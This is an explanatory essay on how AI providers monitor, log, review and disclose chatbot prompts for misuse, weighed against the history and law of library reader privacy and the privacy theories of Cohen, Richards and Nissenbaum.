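# Monitoring AI Prompts for Misuse and the Tradition of Reader Privacy

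## What is prompt monitoring, and why is it compared with watching readers?

Prompt monitoring is the practice in which AI companies, known as providers, check what people type or upload to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt is whatever the user puts in, whether a question, a pasted contract or a photograph. Providers check prompts and replies for several purposes. Misuse monitoring looks for use that breaks the provider's rules or threatens harm to someone, such as planning an attack or running a scam. OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, uses prompts to "prevent fraud, illegal activity, or misuse" under its privacy policy, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

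Prompt monitoring is compared with watching readers because people now ask chatbots questions they might once have taken to an encyclopedia or a reference librarian, and they often explain why they are asking. Libraries have traditionally kept no lasting record of who read what, but a chatbot provider that looks for misuse uses software to examine each question as it arrives, and usually keeps a copy.

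OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). If one user in 100,000 asked about a poison in a given week, that would be 12,000 people, most of them presumably students, nurses, worried dog owners and crime fiction writers.

### One question, from arrival to deletion

One of those writers, a novelist working on a murder mystery, might ask a chatbot how a certain poison acts on the body and how long afterwards a laboratory could detect it. Providers' practices differ, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have published enough to outline what happens to her question.

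The app first combines her question with the provider's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and sometimes notes saved from past chats. It has to add this text because the language model has no memory of its own. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that such models are "stateless", meaning they keep nothing of an exchange after producing their output. Any record that remains exists because someone built the surrounding app to keep it.

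While the model works on a reply, other programs, called classifiers, score the question. A classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category, such as weapons instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are themselves Claude models, prompted or specially trained to spot particular violations, and that several can run at once during a conversation. OpenAI's classifiers also cover images and audio, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*. Both companies also use hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known illegal images. The novelist has uploaded nothing, so only the text tools apply to her.

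The score can change the reply she gets. Anthropic can add to the model's instructions mid-conversation to steer its reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from answering at all. Much of the restraint comes earlier, from training. OpenAI, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), says it wants ChatGPT to discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons while leaving out detailed operational instructions. The novelist will probably learn how the poison works and what the symptoms look like. She may get a vaguer answer about the laboratory, since that information would be the most useful to a poisoner.

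The system then stores the exchange, and for nearly everyone nothing more happens until it is deleted. But if a score exceeds the provider's threshold, the software flags the conversation or the account, and a person may then review it. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate the case for closer investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team unable to keep up with millions of messages.

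OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes penalties ranging from a warning to loss of the account, and users who think the company has made a mistake can appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 bans. Providers report a small number of cases to the police. OpenAI does so when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and its criteria can be met even if the user never states a target, a means or a time.

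The provider eventually deletes the record. The timing depends on the account type, the user's settings, and whether a flag or legal demand is delaying deletion.

### What providers count as misuse

OpenAI prohibits using its services for threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, illicit activity, the destruction of property or computer systems, and attempts to bypass its safeguards. Most of the published discussion concerns six kinds of misuse: violence against people, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse material, and influence operations, which pass off organised propaganda as the opinions of ordinary people.

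A provider can learn much more from a single message in some of these cases than in others. A known image of child sexual abuse is at one extreme, because a match with a database entry is strong evidence by itself, and nothing in the user's other conversations could make the image acceptable. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new tool for detecting this material, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

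Prompts used for fraud can look ordinary. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers a batch of accounts that OpenAI banned. Some of their owners had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. An affectionate letter to a stranger and a letter in the style of a solicitor are both ordinary requests to a chatbot. The fraud lies in using many such letters on people who believe them, which happens mostly outside the chat.

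Influence operations are even harder to detect. The same batch of bans included a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, and any one comment from a campaign like that could pass for a sincere opinion. Anthropic names automated influence operations as an example of behaviour that may appear to break the rules only in aggregate. To find such behaviour, it uses what it calls hierarchical summarization. Software summarizes each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse at the account level.

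A single message is sometimes enough to recognize a threat of violence, as when someone bluntly asks for help with an attack. But OpenAI notes that a message may look harmless alone and more concerning as part of a pattern, within a long conversation or across several. Weapons and cyberattacks raise a similar difficulty, because a researcher and an attacker can break their work into the same harmless-looking steps.

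Misuse monitoring tends to produce records because a program that looks for patterns across messages needs something to compare, whether the conversations themselves, summaries of them or a running score for the account. A program that checks each message on its own can discard it immediately. Keeping more of this material makes scammers easier to find but also leaves a fuller record of what everyone else has been asking.

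### Five acts that share one name

People use the word "monitoring" for at least five different acts, and objections to one of them often get their force from another.

Classifiers can score prompts automatically without a lasting copy or a human reader. OpenAI has previewed a system for business customers, Private Safety Processing, that keeps the content on computers the customer controls or, in a version still in development, on OpenAI's own computers under encryption keys the customer controls. Software looks for misuse there and returns limited safety signals without revealing prompts or responses, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes. The system is also supposed to find patterns across related requests, which would give the provider less need to keep a readable archive for that purpose.

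Logging means storing the conversation, or facts about it such as the time and the score. The log can hold more than the user saw. Before answering, a chatbot may generate intermediate text and retrieve saved details about the user, and Zweifel-Keegan thinks this hidden material is probably stored in some form. In the novelist's case, that could include the model's reasoning about whether she sounds like a novelist.

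Retention is how long the record is kept. A provider could log everything and erase it within the hour, or log very little and keep it for years. Zweifel-Keegan points out that personal information can be hard to delete from chatbots with a memory feature, because they turn past conversations into mathematical shorthand for later use, and information in this form can sit deep in the system.

In human review, the provider's employees or contractors read users' conversations, and they do so for more than one purpose. OpenAI has reportedly hired hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT logs and improve the replies, in an effort called Project Lilly, according to Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Some of those logs contain personal information. A person may therefore read the novelist's question even if no classifier flagged it. An estimate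 of how much misuse monitoring reduces privacy should exclude the reading that would happen without it.

Disclosure means that the record, or information drawn from it, reaches someone outside the company. Sometimes the provider chooses to disclose, as in a referral, where it decides to report a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is roughly one for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI published no baseline, so the figure does not show whether referrals are rising, and it also does not show how many were warranted. The company may also alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if staff see possible signs of acute distress, but the parents cannot read the conversations.

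At other times the law forces the provider's hand, which is called compelled disclosure. Three instruments matter in the United States:

- A subpoena is a formal demand for records or testimony, which a grand jury, a prosecutor, some government agencies or a lawyer in a civil lawsuit can issue, usually without a judge's approving it beforehand.
- A court order is a command from a judge, who in the case of stored electronic records may ask investigators for specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.
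- A warrant authorises a search, and only a judge or magistrate can issue one, after investigators swear to facts that establish probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

These requests may be for the content of conversations or only for related details, such as the name on an account. Anthropic lists both kinds among the requests it handles, along with emergency requests.

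The five acts do not have to happen together. Before the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's software flagged the future suspect's conversations, staff discussed them, and the company blocked the account but did not tell the police, The Decoder reported. A subpoena can also force a company to hand over a conversation that no classifier flagged and no employee opened, if it is still on the server.

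### The poisoner and the novelist

Suppose a man who intends to kill his wife types the novelist's question, word for word. A classifier given only that message must score both of them the same. Their other messages differ, since she has spent a month asking about chapter endings and police ranks, while he has been asking about his wife's heart medication and her life insurance. A reviewer who reads those messages can probably tell which is which. But the reviewer clears the novelist by reading her unfinished book, so trying to avoid false accusations leads to more reading of innocent people's conversations.

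The novelist's question also stays in the log after she has finished her research. If her own husband dies suddenly two years later, the question would look very bad to an investigator who found it, and the manuscript that explains it may be on a laptop nobody has opened. At a library, she could have read a toxicology handbook at a table without leaving a record. If she had borrowed it, many libraries would have deleted the link between the book and her name soon after she returned it.

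This has to be weighed against the safety of the person being poisoned, who is not a party to the conversation, did not agree to any privacy policy, and may have no other warning, since the provider could be the only outsider to hold the plan in writing. A provider that kept and examined no prompts would protect the murderer as completely as the novelist. Defenders of monitoring can also fairly say that the library is an imperfect model, because a handbook gives every reader the same page, while a chatbot takes follow-up questions and fits its answers to the reader's circumstances. The provider's own system writes those answers, which gives the company a responsibility for what they enable that a librarian who hands over a book does not obviously share.

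The comparison is also weak in the other direction, because a prompt usually reveals more than a loan does. A borrowing record would show that the novelist took out a book on poisons, but not whether she wanted it for the chapter on arsenic or the chapter on snakes. Her conversation shows her exact question, her reason for asking, whatever she asked next, and possibly what she told the chatbot about her marriage the week before. A former reviewer, whom the Pulitzer Center story calls Sarah, used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living".

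## Why do libraries avoid keeping records of what people read?

American libraries avoid keeping reading records because police, tax agents, employers and reporters have all asked for them, and a library cannot hand over a record it no longer has. The practice is based on reader privacy, the norm that nobody should disclose what a person reads or looks up. This norm is newer than the public library. Librarians wrote it into their professional ethics in 1939, and the first state law to support it came forty years later.

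### How librarians came to care

In 1906 agents of the Russian czar watched New York's libraries to see who asked for books on anarchism. Staff at the Astor Library, a forerunner of the New York Public Library, apparently helped them. The agents followed one reader, nineteen-year-old Henry Melnek, to his home and found that he still had two of the library's books, one of them *Around the World in Eighty Days*. Police arrested him for theft. The librarian kept the agents' identities secret but told the court that Melnek usually asked for works on anarchy and socialism. Witt (2017), in *The Evolution of Privacy within the American Library Association, 1906–2002*, found no organised protest from the profession.

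A few years later Arthur Bostwick, a former president of the American Library Association (ALA), described other people who wanted to see the files, including police looking for a fugitive, private detectives, creditors, and a wife searching for her runaway husband. Bostwick thought a library should not reveal a user's whereabouts against his wishes without a court order, partly because doing so was unjust and partly because it would scare off readers the library wanted.

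The ALA's 1939 code of ethics made this a duty. According to Witt, the association began revising its code during the Depression, when many librarians were out of work and hoped that rules like those of doctors and lawyers would raise their standing. A draft of May 1938 included confidentiality, but the November revision dropped it and required librarians to look after library property. The final text, of February 1939, restored the clause, obliging librarians "to treat as confidential any private information obtained through contact with library ...".

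In the spring of 1970, agents of the Internal Revenue Service, which then enforced federal explosives law, asked the Milwaukee Public Library who had been borrowing books on explosives and guerrilla warfare. The library refused to tell them. Kawasaki and Lee's *Historical Development of Confidentiality of Library Records in the United States* reports that the agents then obtained an opinion from the city attorney that circulation records were public records, and used it to get the information. Agents made similar visits in Atlanta and Cleveland. Literary Hub's *The Spy Who Shushed Me* recounts that Treasury Secretary David Kennedy told Congress these were three or four isolated investigations and that nobody was checking lending lists systematically. That may well have been true, but the Milwaukee librarians had learned that the city attorney could overrule their code of ethics.

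The ALA's executive board responded that July with an advisory statement, printed in full in College & Research Libraries News' *ALA Executive Board Warns Against Access to Circulation Lists*. In it, the board accused the government of trying to turn circulation records into "suspect lists". The ALA's council made the board's advice official in its *Policy on Confidentiality of Library Records* (1971). Under the policy, each library should formally declare its circulation records confidential, tell its staff to give them to no government agency without a subpoena, court order or similar legal process, and resist even those until someone has shown good cause in court. In practice, the library's lawyer checks whether the demand is in proper form and adequately justified, and insists on corrections if it is not. A library that follows the policy will still hand over records if investigators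 have a good enough reason.

Under the FBI's Library Awareness Program, agents visited mainly scientific and technical libraries and asked staff to report on users who might be working for hostile powers. The bureau suspected that Soviet bloc agents were collecting technical data from the open shelves. After the program became public in 1987, the FBI said it was confined to the New York area. Duane Webster of the Association of Research Libraries told a House subcommittee that eighteen libraries had reported approaches, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). College & Research Libraries News reported that the FBI's written testimony described visits outside New York as following up specific leads, while librarians gave examples of agents asking in general terms what people were reading. Documents released later showed that the bureau had also run checks on the program's critics. In the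 Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes*, a spokesman called the checks "minimal".

### What the state laws cover

According to Kawasaki and Lee, Virginia passed the first library confidentiality law in 1979, and Colorado passed the twenty-third in 1983. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia now have one, according to the American Library Association's *State Privacy Laws Regarding Library Records*. Libraries in the other two states, Kentucky and Hawaii, rely on official opinions. In *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Daignault, Lim and Ferri (2026) point out that Kentucky's two attorney general opinions lack the full force of law, so a library there would face no penalty for opening its records to the public.

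These statutes address what went wrong in Milwaukee. A public library is usually part of local government, and public-records laws let anyone inspect many government files. Some states therefore exempt library records from those laws, and others put a confidentiality rule in their library code.

New York and Missouri show how much the details vary. New York's rule is a single sentence, reproduced in the New York State Unified Court System's *Library records (CPLR 4509)*. Missouri legislators have updated theirs, which Daignault and colleagues summarise, for e-books and outside contractors.

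| | New York | Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Any that identify a user, including loans, database searches, reference queries and photocopy requests | Any that identify someone as having requested, used or borrowed material, and others that name users |
| Who must comply | Public, school, college, university and free association libraries, and library systems | Libraries, their employees and agents, and contractors that maintain their records |
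| Consent | The library must disclose at the user's request or with the user's consent | The library may disclose at the user's written request |
| Library operations | The library may disclose what its "proper operation" needs | No such route, but the law does not cover anonymous material kept for studying circulation |
| Courts | A subpoena, a court order or another statute's requirement | A court order, if disclosure is necessary to protect public safety or prosecute a crime |
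| Remedy | None in the text | A complaint to the attorney general, or a lawsuit for damages |

The row on courts matters most in practice. In New York, a subpoena is enough to obtain records, although the library can ask a judge to cancel it. In Missouri, a judge must approve disclosure first, and there must be a reason for it. Some states go further. Pennsylvania allows disclosure only by court order in a criminal case, so divorce lawyers and employers cannot get the records. Arkansas does not allow evidence obtained in breach of its library law to be used in any trial.

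New York's 1982 law protected only circulation records. In 1988, after staff and faculty at the state university in Buffalo asked for broader protection, the legislature added other records, including reference queries, which are the closest thing in library law to AI prompts, and database searches.

A printing company tested the wider law in the 1990s. It believed that employees at its Saratoga Springs plant were using its computers to reach the internet through a free library service, running up more than $23,000 in telephone charges and using 1,770 hours of work time. It had nine library identification numbers and asked the court for the names of the people they belonged to. The judge refused in *Quad/Graphics, Inc. v. Southern Adirondack Library System*, as published by FindLaw. He noted that there was no criminal complaint before him, and reasoned that if he helped this employer, parents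 and spouses would make similar requests.

Criminal investigators have had more success getting library records, though sometimes only after a wait. In November 1983, a staff member at the public library in Oneonta, New York, found handwritten notes in a returned book of tributes to John F. Kennedy. The writer promised to kill President Reagan on a stated date. The library's director, Marie Bruce, reported the threat the next day but would not name the borrower without a subpoena. Kawasaki and Lee write that a Secret Service agent threw her copy of the statute on the floor and pressed her to accept responsibility in writing for any attack on the president. A grand jury subpoena arrived on 16 November, she disclosed the record on the 18th, and agents arrested the borrower six hours later.

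Bruce told the authorities about the danger immediately but required them to go through the legal process to get the name. That took eight days, which did no harm because the date in the note was three months away. If the date had been the next morning, she would have faced a much harder choice, because New York's statute has no exception for emergencies.

Investigators may learn little even from a record they obtain lawfully. In October 1985, Sylvia Seegrist borrowed books from a Pennsylvania library and, about an hour and a half later, opened fire at a shopping mall, killing three people. The library gave her borrowing record to both sides in the case under a court order. The prosecutor read it as evidence of careful planning, and her lawyers as evidence of severe mental illness.

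### Cattle mutilations and the search for readers

In each of those cases the investigators had a particular person in mind, or at least a particular book with a threat in it. *Brown v. Johnston* began instead with a list of titles. In 1979 an Iowa state agent investigating cattle mutilations asked the Des Moines Public Library for its circulation records. The library refused, and the county attorney then obtained a subpoena for the names of everyone who had borrowed certain books, mostly about witchcraft. A cardholder, Steven Brown, sued to stop it, as did the library's board.

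They lost in *Brown v. Johnston* (1983), where the Supreme Court of Iowa held that the state's confidentiality law limited the general public's right to inspect records but did not restrict a prosecutor's subpoena. The law also made an exception for records "ordered by a court", and Iowa's rules required a court to approve such subpoenas.

Brown and the board also argued on constitutional grounds that people would stop borrowing unpopular or controversial books if others could find out. The court was willing to assume that library users had some constitutional privilege, but said it must be weighed against society's need for the information, and that the state's interest in well-founded criminal charges came first. When the plaintiffs objected that the investigators had no suspect, the court replied that they were presumably looking in order to find one. By that reasoning, police who know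 almost nothing about a crime can ask for a list of everyone who read about something that might be connected with it.

A Texas judge took the opposite view in 1990. A prosecutor investigating the abandonment of a child had subpoenaed the names, addresses and telephone numbers of everyone who had borrowed books on childbirth from the Decatur Public Library in the previous nine months. There was no evidence that whoever left the child had borrowed any. The judge called the subpoena a fishing expedition and cancelled it. His trial court ruling carries less weight than the Iowa Supreme Court's, but he looked more closely at whether the records were likely to help.

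The Iowa Legislature also addressed the question in *An Act relating to access to library records by criminal justice agencies*, a bill on what a judge must do before approving an order to examine library records. The state's current code lets criminal justice agencies see such records only when they are investigating a particular person or organisation suspected of a known crime, and only if a judge finds a compelling need. The witchcraft subpoena would not meet these requirements. Investigators have since made similar demands of bookshops and search engines, with mixed results.

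### Section 215 and the Connecticut librarians

State laws offered little protection against the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Most state laws allow disclosure under a court order, and federal law overrides them where the two conflict. Section 215 of the act let the FBI ask a secret court to order any business or institution, including libraries and bookshops, to produce records for terrorism and spying investigations. A library that received such an order could not tell the reader, or almost anyone else.

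Librarians campaigned hard against the section, perhaps harder than its use against them warranted. Attorney General John Ashcroft disclosed in September 2003 that the Justice Department had not yet used it. But because of the secrecy rule, the public had to take the government's word for this, then and later. The section expired in March 2020 but still applies to investigations already open at that time, according to Spyscape's *Surveillance in the Stacks*.

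The best-known confrontation involved a different power, the national security letter, which is a demand the FBI can issue without going to a judge. In July 2005 agents brought one to Library Connection, a non-profit that ran a shared computer system for a group of Connecticut libraries. They wanted to know who had used a particular internet address during a 45-minute period that February. The letter forbade the organisation to reveal that it had received it.

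Four of its librarians sued as "John Doe". That September, a federal judge ruled that the ban on speaking violated the First Amendment, but the ban stayed in force while the government appealed. The librarians therefore had to keep quiet while Congress debated renewing the PATRIOT Act. The government dropped the ban in April 2006, a few weeks after Congress voted, and withdrew the demand for records in June.

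In the Connecticut letter, the FBI treated the libraries as an internet service, using a law written for communications companies to seek connection records that had nothing to do with borrowing. When Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act, it exempted libraries from this kind of letter in their traditional role, but not when they provide electronic communications services.

### Deleting the link

Librarians responded by keeping fewer records. In January 2003, during the fight over the PATRIOT Act, the American Library Association advised libraries not to create unnecessary circulation records or keep any record longer than their operations require, according to Today in Civil Liberties History.

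A library's software keeps a record for each book and each borrower. When someone borrows a book, the software links the two records so the library knows who has the book and when it is due. After the book is returned, the library no longer needs the link, so the software can delete it and add one to the count of times the book has been borrowed. The library can still see that its toxicology handbook is popular and buy a second copy, without keeping a record of who borrowed the first.

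Many libraries used to have borrowers sign a card that stayed with the book, so anyone who opened the book could see who had borrowed it before. Tennessee's attorney general concluded in 1988 that such a system violated the state's confidentiality law.

Even libraries that delete borrowing records keep the link between a reader and a book while the book is overdue or a fine is unpaid, and some let readers save their own borrowing history. Copies of deleted records can survive in backups, server logs and outside suppliers' systems, and an ALA resolution on retention calls for libraries to delete those too. Oklahoma's attorney general has said that the register of who used which public computer is confidential, and a library can go further by wiping the details of each session when the user logs out.

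Deleting records can also make it harder to investigate a threat. The Oneonta book was back at the library when the staff found the threats in it. If the library had deleted the link between the book and its borrower on return, Bruce could have truthfully told the grand jury that there was no record to hand over, and the agents would have had to find the writer some other way. Librarians who delete records accept that this will occasionally happen because deletion protects every other borrower from a search like the one in Des Moines.

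### Filters that need no names

Libraries do restrict some material, but their main tool for doing so, the internet filter, works without a record of what people read. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires libraries that accept certain federal grants or discounts for internet access to use filters that block obscene images, child pornography and, when a minor is at the computer, images harmful to minors. A filter checks each requested page against a list of blocked sites or categories and blocks any match. This can be done without identifying the user, and the act states that it does not require libraries to track any identifiable user.

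The ALA challenged the law and lost at the Supreme Court in 2003, six votes to three, with no majority opinion. Everyone accepted that filters wrongly block much harmless material. Several justices were reassured that an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or switch off the filter and, according to the government's lawyer, would not have to explain why. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that if a library could not do this promptly, an adult kept from reading lawful material might still have a case.

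A teenager's father who wants a page about sexual health unblocked has to reveal that to a librarian. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion treated the embarrassment of asking as constitutionally acceptable. Asking still exposes less than a permanent log would, because only people blocked by the filter have to ask, and the librarian doesn't have to write anything down.

The filter can preserve this privacy because it is crude. It would either block a page on poisons for both a novelist and a murderer or allow it for both, and it cannot detect that someone has returned five days in a row with increasingly specific questions. Library confidentiality also does not protect everything that happens at a library computer. In 2014, Alabama's attorney general advised that staff may use registration records to report patrons who commit crimes on library property. The case involved child pornography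 that users could reach only by getting around the filter.

### AI tools and outside suppliers

The American Library Association applies the same principles to digital services. *Privacy*, its interpretation of the profession's bill of rights, describes the right to privacy as being able to seek information "in person or online without fear of judgment". The association's advice on state laws recommends that library policies treat online search histories, database searches and reference interviews as confidential. A question typed into a library's own chatbot would belong on the same list.

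However, libraries increasingly rely on outside companies to run the services they offer. These companies supply most e-books and databases, and Daignault and colleagues report that they are adding AI to process user data and to recommend books based on a reader's previous activity. Such recommendations depend on the history that libraries delete from their own systems. Libraries also release borrowing statistics without names, and Daignault and colleagues warn that an AI company could identify some of the readers.

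A library can try to protect readers' data by contract, for instance by limiting what a supplier may store and forbidding it to train models on the data. *Protecting Privacy in Libraries as AI Adoption Accelerates* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) notes that suppliers are using AI in "building, improving, and refining products", and that libraries can draw on state AI and privacy laws when they negotiate. Six states have AI laws that apply to companies across industries. A small-town library probably has little leverage over a national e-book supplier, whatever the law in its state.

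Most library confidentiality statutes do not apply directly to a library's suppliers. Missouri's does, and Michigan's covers anyone who performs services for a library under a written contract. Montana lets readers sue anyone who breaks its library law, but only for actual damages or $100, whichever is greater, which would be a small sum for a large technology company.

A library has even less control over a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's provider has no contract with the library. Daignault and colleagues think New York's law would probably protect conversations with an AI system that a library runs for its users. They think Arkansas's protection of "computer database searches" likely covers a library's own AI search tool but not ChatGPT. So if the novelist asks ChatGPT about poisons from a library computer, the library can wipe the session when she logs out and refuse to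 say that she was there, but OpenAI will still have her question and won't be bound by the library's promise.

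## Why protect reading from observers, and does the argument extend to prompts?

Librarians defended reader privacy mostly by pointing to what agents and prosecutors did with borrowing records. Two American law professors, Julie Cohen and Neil Richards, later argued more generally that people who cannot read and think unobserved will have less to say in public. Helen Nissenbaum, who studies technology and ethics, developed a way to judge whether a flow of information suits the setting it comes from. All three did this work before chatbots were widely used, and one of Cohen's premises holds much better for a library book than for a prompt.

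### From reading to speech

*A Right to Read Anonymously* (Cohen, 1996) discusses software that publishers wanted to use to track and charge for copyrighted digital works. Cohen described what could happen if she bought a collection of essays online. The publisher could record her name and purchase, and insert code in the file that reported each time she opened an essay. It could charge her separately to browse, print or copy an extract, then combine the records with other data about her and sell the result. The publisher didn't need to do any of this to get paid. It could delete a buyer's name once the payment arrived, much as library software can delete the link between a borrower and a returned book.

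Cohen's main argument is that people form opinions in response to what they have heard or read, so a law that protects a speaker but lets others inspect the reading behind the speech protects only the last step. She imagined two people forming a view of Hillary Clinton, one after months of Rush Limbaugh's bulletins and anti-feminist discussion groups, the other after a judicious mixture of newspaper columns and scholarship. The First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech, protects both equally when they speak. Cohen thought it should also protect everything they read on the way, because readers who fear exposure will avoid controversial subjects, where their reading matters most to public debate.

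Cohen also had reasons that do not depend on fear. What a person reads reveals tastes and beliefs, which is why marketers value this information, and she held that readers should be free to keep it to themselves, as authors are free to publish anonymously. Reading can also mislead an observer. Someone who joins an organisation has at least chosen to associate with it, but a scholar may read *The Turner Diaries*, a white supremacist novel, while wanting nothing to do with the movement around it.

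Cohen also answered the usual argument against anonymity, that people who harm others should be accountable for it. She replied that an anonymous reader, unlike an anonymous speaker, cannot defame or harass anyone, because "the mere act of reading cannot injure". She allowed an exception for trade secrets, where simply obtaining the information may do damage.

The First Amendment right she argued for would restrain only governments, not private publishers that track their customers, so she asked Congress for a statute to shield reading habits. She also accepted that a sufficiently important interest, such as protecting children, could override a reader's anonymity. She found only one reported First Amendment challenge to a prosecutor's subpoena for library circulation records, the Iowa witchcraft case *Brown v. Johnston*, and the readers lost.

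### Thought first, then power

Richards (2008), in *Intellectual Privacy*, starts from freedom of thought. He argues that people who want to say something interesting in public need room to develop it in private, so the places where they think, what they read, and their confidential communications should be protected. He also argues that free speech depends on rules protecting records of intellectual activity. In his view, this makes them different from other privacy rules, which lawyers often see as in tension with free speech because they stop people from passing on facts.

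In *The Dangers of Surveillance*, Richards (2013) argued that watching also gives the watcher power over the watched. An official who holds a record of someone's private interests can blackmail him, discriminate against him, or enforce a minor law against him because he is a critic. The official can do this even if the person did not know about the record and so never changed what he read.

Richards concluded that the law should prohibit domestic surveillance programs whose existence is secret, and that total surveillance is illegitimate even when it is public. He also treated surveillance by companies and by the state as parts of one problem. This matters for AI providers because an investigator may later demand the prompts that a company logs for its own purposes. His rule about secrecy is easier for them to satisfy, because it covers only programs whose existence is secret. A provider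 can announce its monitoring and still hide the exact thresholds so that scammers cannot stay just below them.

### The argument in premises

Cohen's and Richards's reasoning can be combined into one argument:

1. People form opinions by reading, asking questions and trying out ideas, well before they say anything in public.
2. People who think someone may be watching avoid some lawful reading and some lawful questions, especially on unpopular or embarrassing subjects. *(This is the empirical premise.)*
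3. A record of what a person reads gives its holder power over that person, whether or not the person knows about it.
4. Reading injures nobody, so observers seldom have a good enough reason to watch it.
5. A society that values free speech should protect the forming of opinions as well as their expression.

Therefore, companies and governments should not observe what people read, or keep records of it, unless they have a strong and specific reason.

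The claim about avoidance needs empirical evidence, which researchers have looked for in surveys, experiments and search data. The size of the effect matters as much as its existence, because hesitating briefly before searching for a symptom does little harm, while never asking about it could be fatal. The other premises are also partly factual, but few people doubt that reading shapes opinions or that an official could misuse a damaging file.

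Even if researchers found no chilling effect, the claim about power would still support limits on keeping and sharing records. It would give much less reason to object to an automated check that leaves no record.

### What changes when the reader types a question

Prompts fit the argument's first premise better than loan records do, because people often write them before they have worked out what they think. A man who is losing his religious faith might put his doubts to a chatbot for weeks before he mentions them to his wife. Another user might type a crude opinion about immigration to find out what is wrong with it. Richards argues for protecting the study, the library and the conversation with a trusted friend, and these two users are using the chatbot in place of all three.

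The claim that reading injures nobody is harder to extend to prompts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a certain poison acts on the body. The answer could come from a handbook, and Cohen's reasoning covers it. But if he asks how much he would need for a man of his brother-in-law's weight, he is asking for a calculation that no handbook contains. He might then ask an AI system with a web browser to find a seller and fill in the order form. By then he is asking for help with a killing, not just reading, and a human assistant who knowingly gave that help could go to prison.

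The same applies to a scammer who wants a letter he can send to convince a widow that her bank is writing to her, rather than to learn about such letters.

So the premise fails for prompts that ask for help with a harm, and holds for those that seek only information or argument. But users' wording doesn't reliably reveal which kind of prompt they have written. A murderer can claim to be writing a novel, and the novelist may also need the dose for her detective to work out.

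Critics of the library comparison also point out that the provider takes part in the exchange. Cohen considered a version of this objection when she asked whether publishers' own right not to speak lets them refuse to deal with anonymous readers. She thought it did not for most works. An author writes and publishes a novel before any particular customer buys it, so a publisher that demands the customer's name usually wants it only for its own records. She thought the right had more force for works intended for a limited audience, and for some e-mail, where the sender chooses whom to address.

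A chatbot's reply is closer to the e-mail, because the provider's system composes it for one person after the question arrives. This gives the provider a fair claim to examine a question before answering it. The claim supports scoring the prompt and refusing to help, because it concerns only what the provider itself produces. The provider needs a further reason to store the prompt for years or send it to somebody else, such as finding a scammer whose messages look suspicious only when someone compares them.

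### "Users know a company is involved"

Some defenders of monitoring argue that nobody has to use a chatbot, that every user knows a company is at the other end, and that the privacy policy describes the checks. But library borrowers also know that the librarian can see what they borrow, and few of them take this as permission for the librarian to tell their employers. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) offers a theory of why they would object.

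On Nissenbaum's account, every setting has norms about information, and a flow of information respects privacy when it follows them. Norms of appropriateness govern what information people may reveal in that setting, and norms of distribution govern who may pass it on and to whom. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that in a medical setting, it is appropriate for a patient to share details of his physical condition but not of his salary. Nissenbaum built her account on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have their own standards of justice.

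A later version of the theory, which Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, sets out, identifies what one must specify before judging a flow:

- the actors, meaning the person the information is about, the sender and the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information moves, such as in confidence.

Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Patients accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist when necessary, but they would be shocked if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot about a rash has accepted sending medical information to a company to get an answer. That doesn't settle whether a contractor may read her question to improve the product, or whether her husband's divorce lawyer may have it.

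A provider might reply that its privacy policy lists these other recipients and that she agreed to it. Nissenbaum doubts that such agreement can justify much, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A policy that describes every data flow and exception is too long and complicated for people to understand, or even read, but a short, plain one leaves out details that would affect their decision. For prompt monitoring, those details include which scores lead to human review and how long the provider keeps a flagged conversation.

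Patients also sign forms they do not fully understand, and most people accept that system. Nissenbaum attributes this mostly to trust in the doctor's long training, the state's licensing board, oversight by colleagues and the profession's code of ethics, rather than to the form itself. Online, she argues, people have only the agreement to rely on.

The argument that users know about the monitoring is also hard to reconcile with the empirical premise that monitoring deters questions. Users who constantly remember that a company is checking their questions are the most likely to avoid asking them, while those who forget will ask freely, but it is hard to say they have accepted the monitoring in any serious sense.

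Contextual integrity also has a weakness here, because it relies on established norms to evaluate new practices, and chatbots are too recent to have many. Nissenbaum advises looking for guidance in older settings with similar purposes, where people have had time to work out norms that balance different interests. At least four such settings could offer guidance on prompts.

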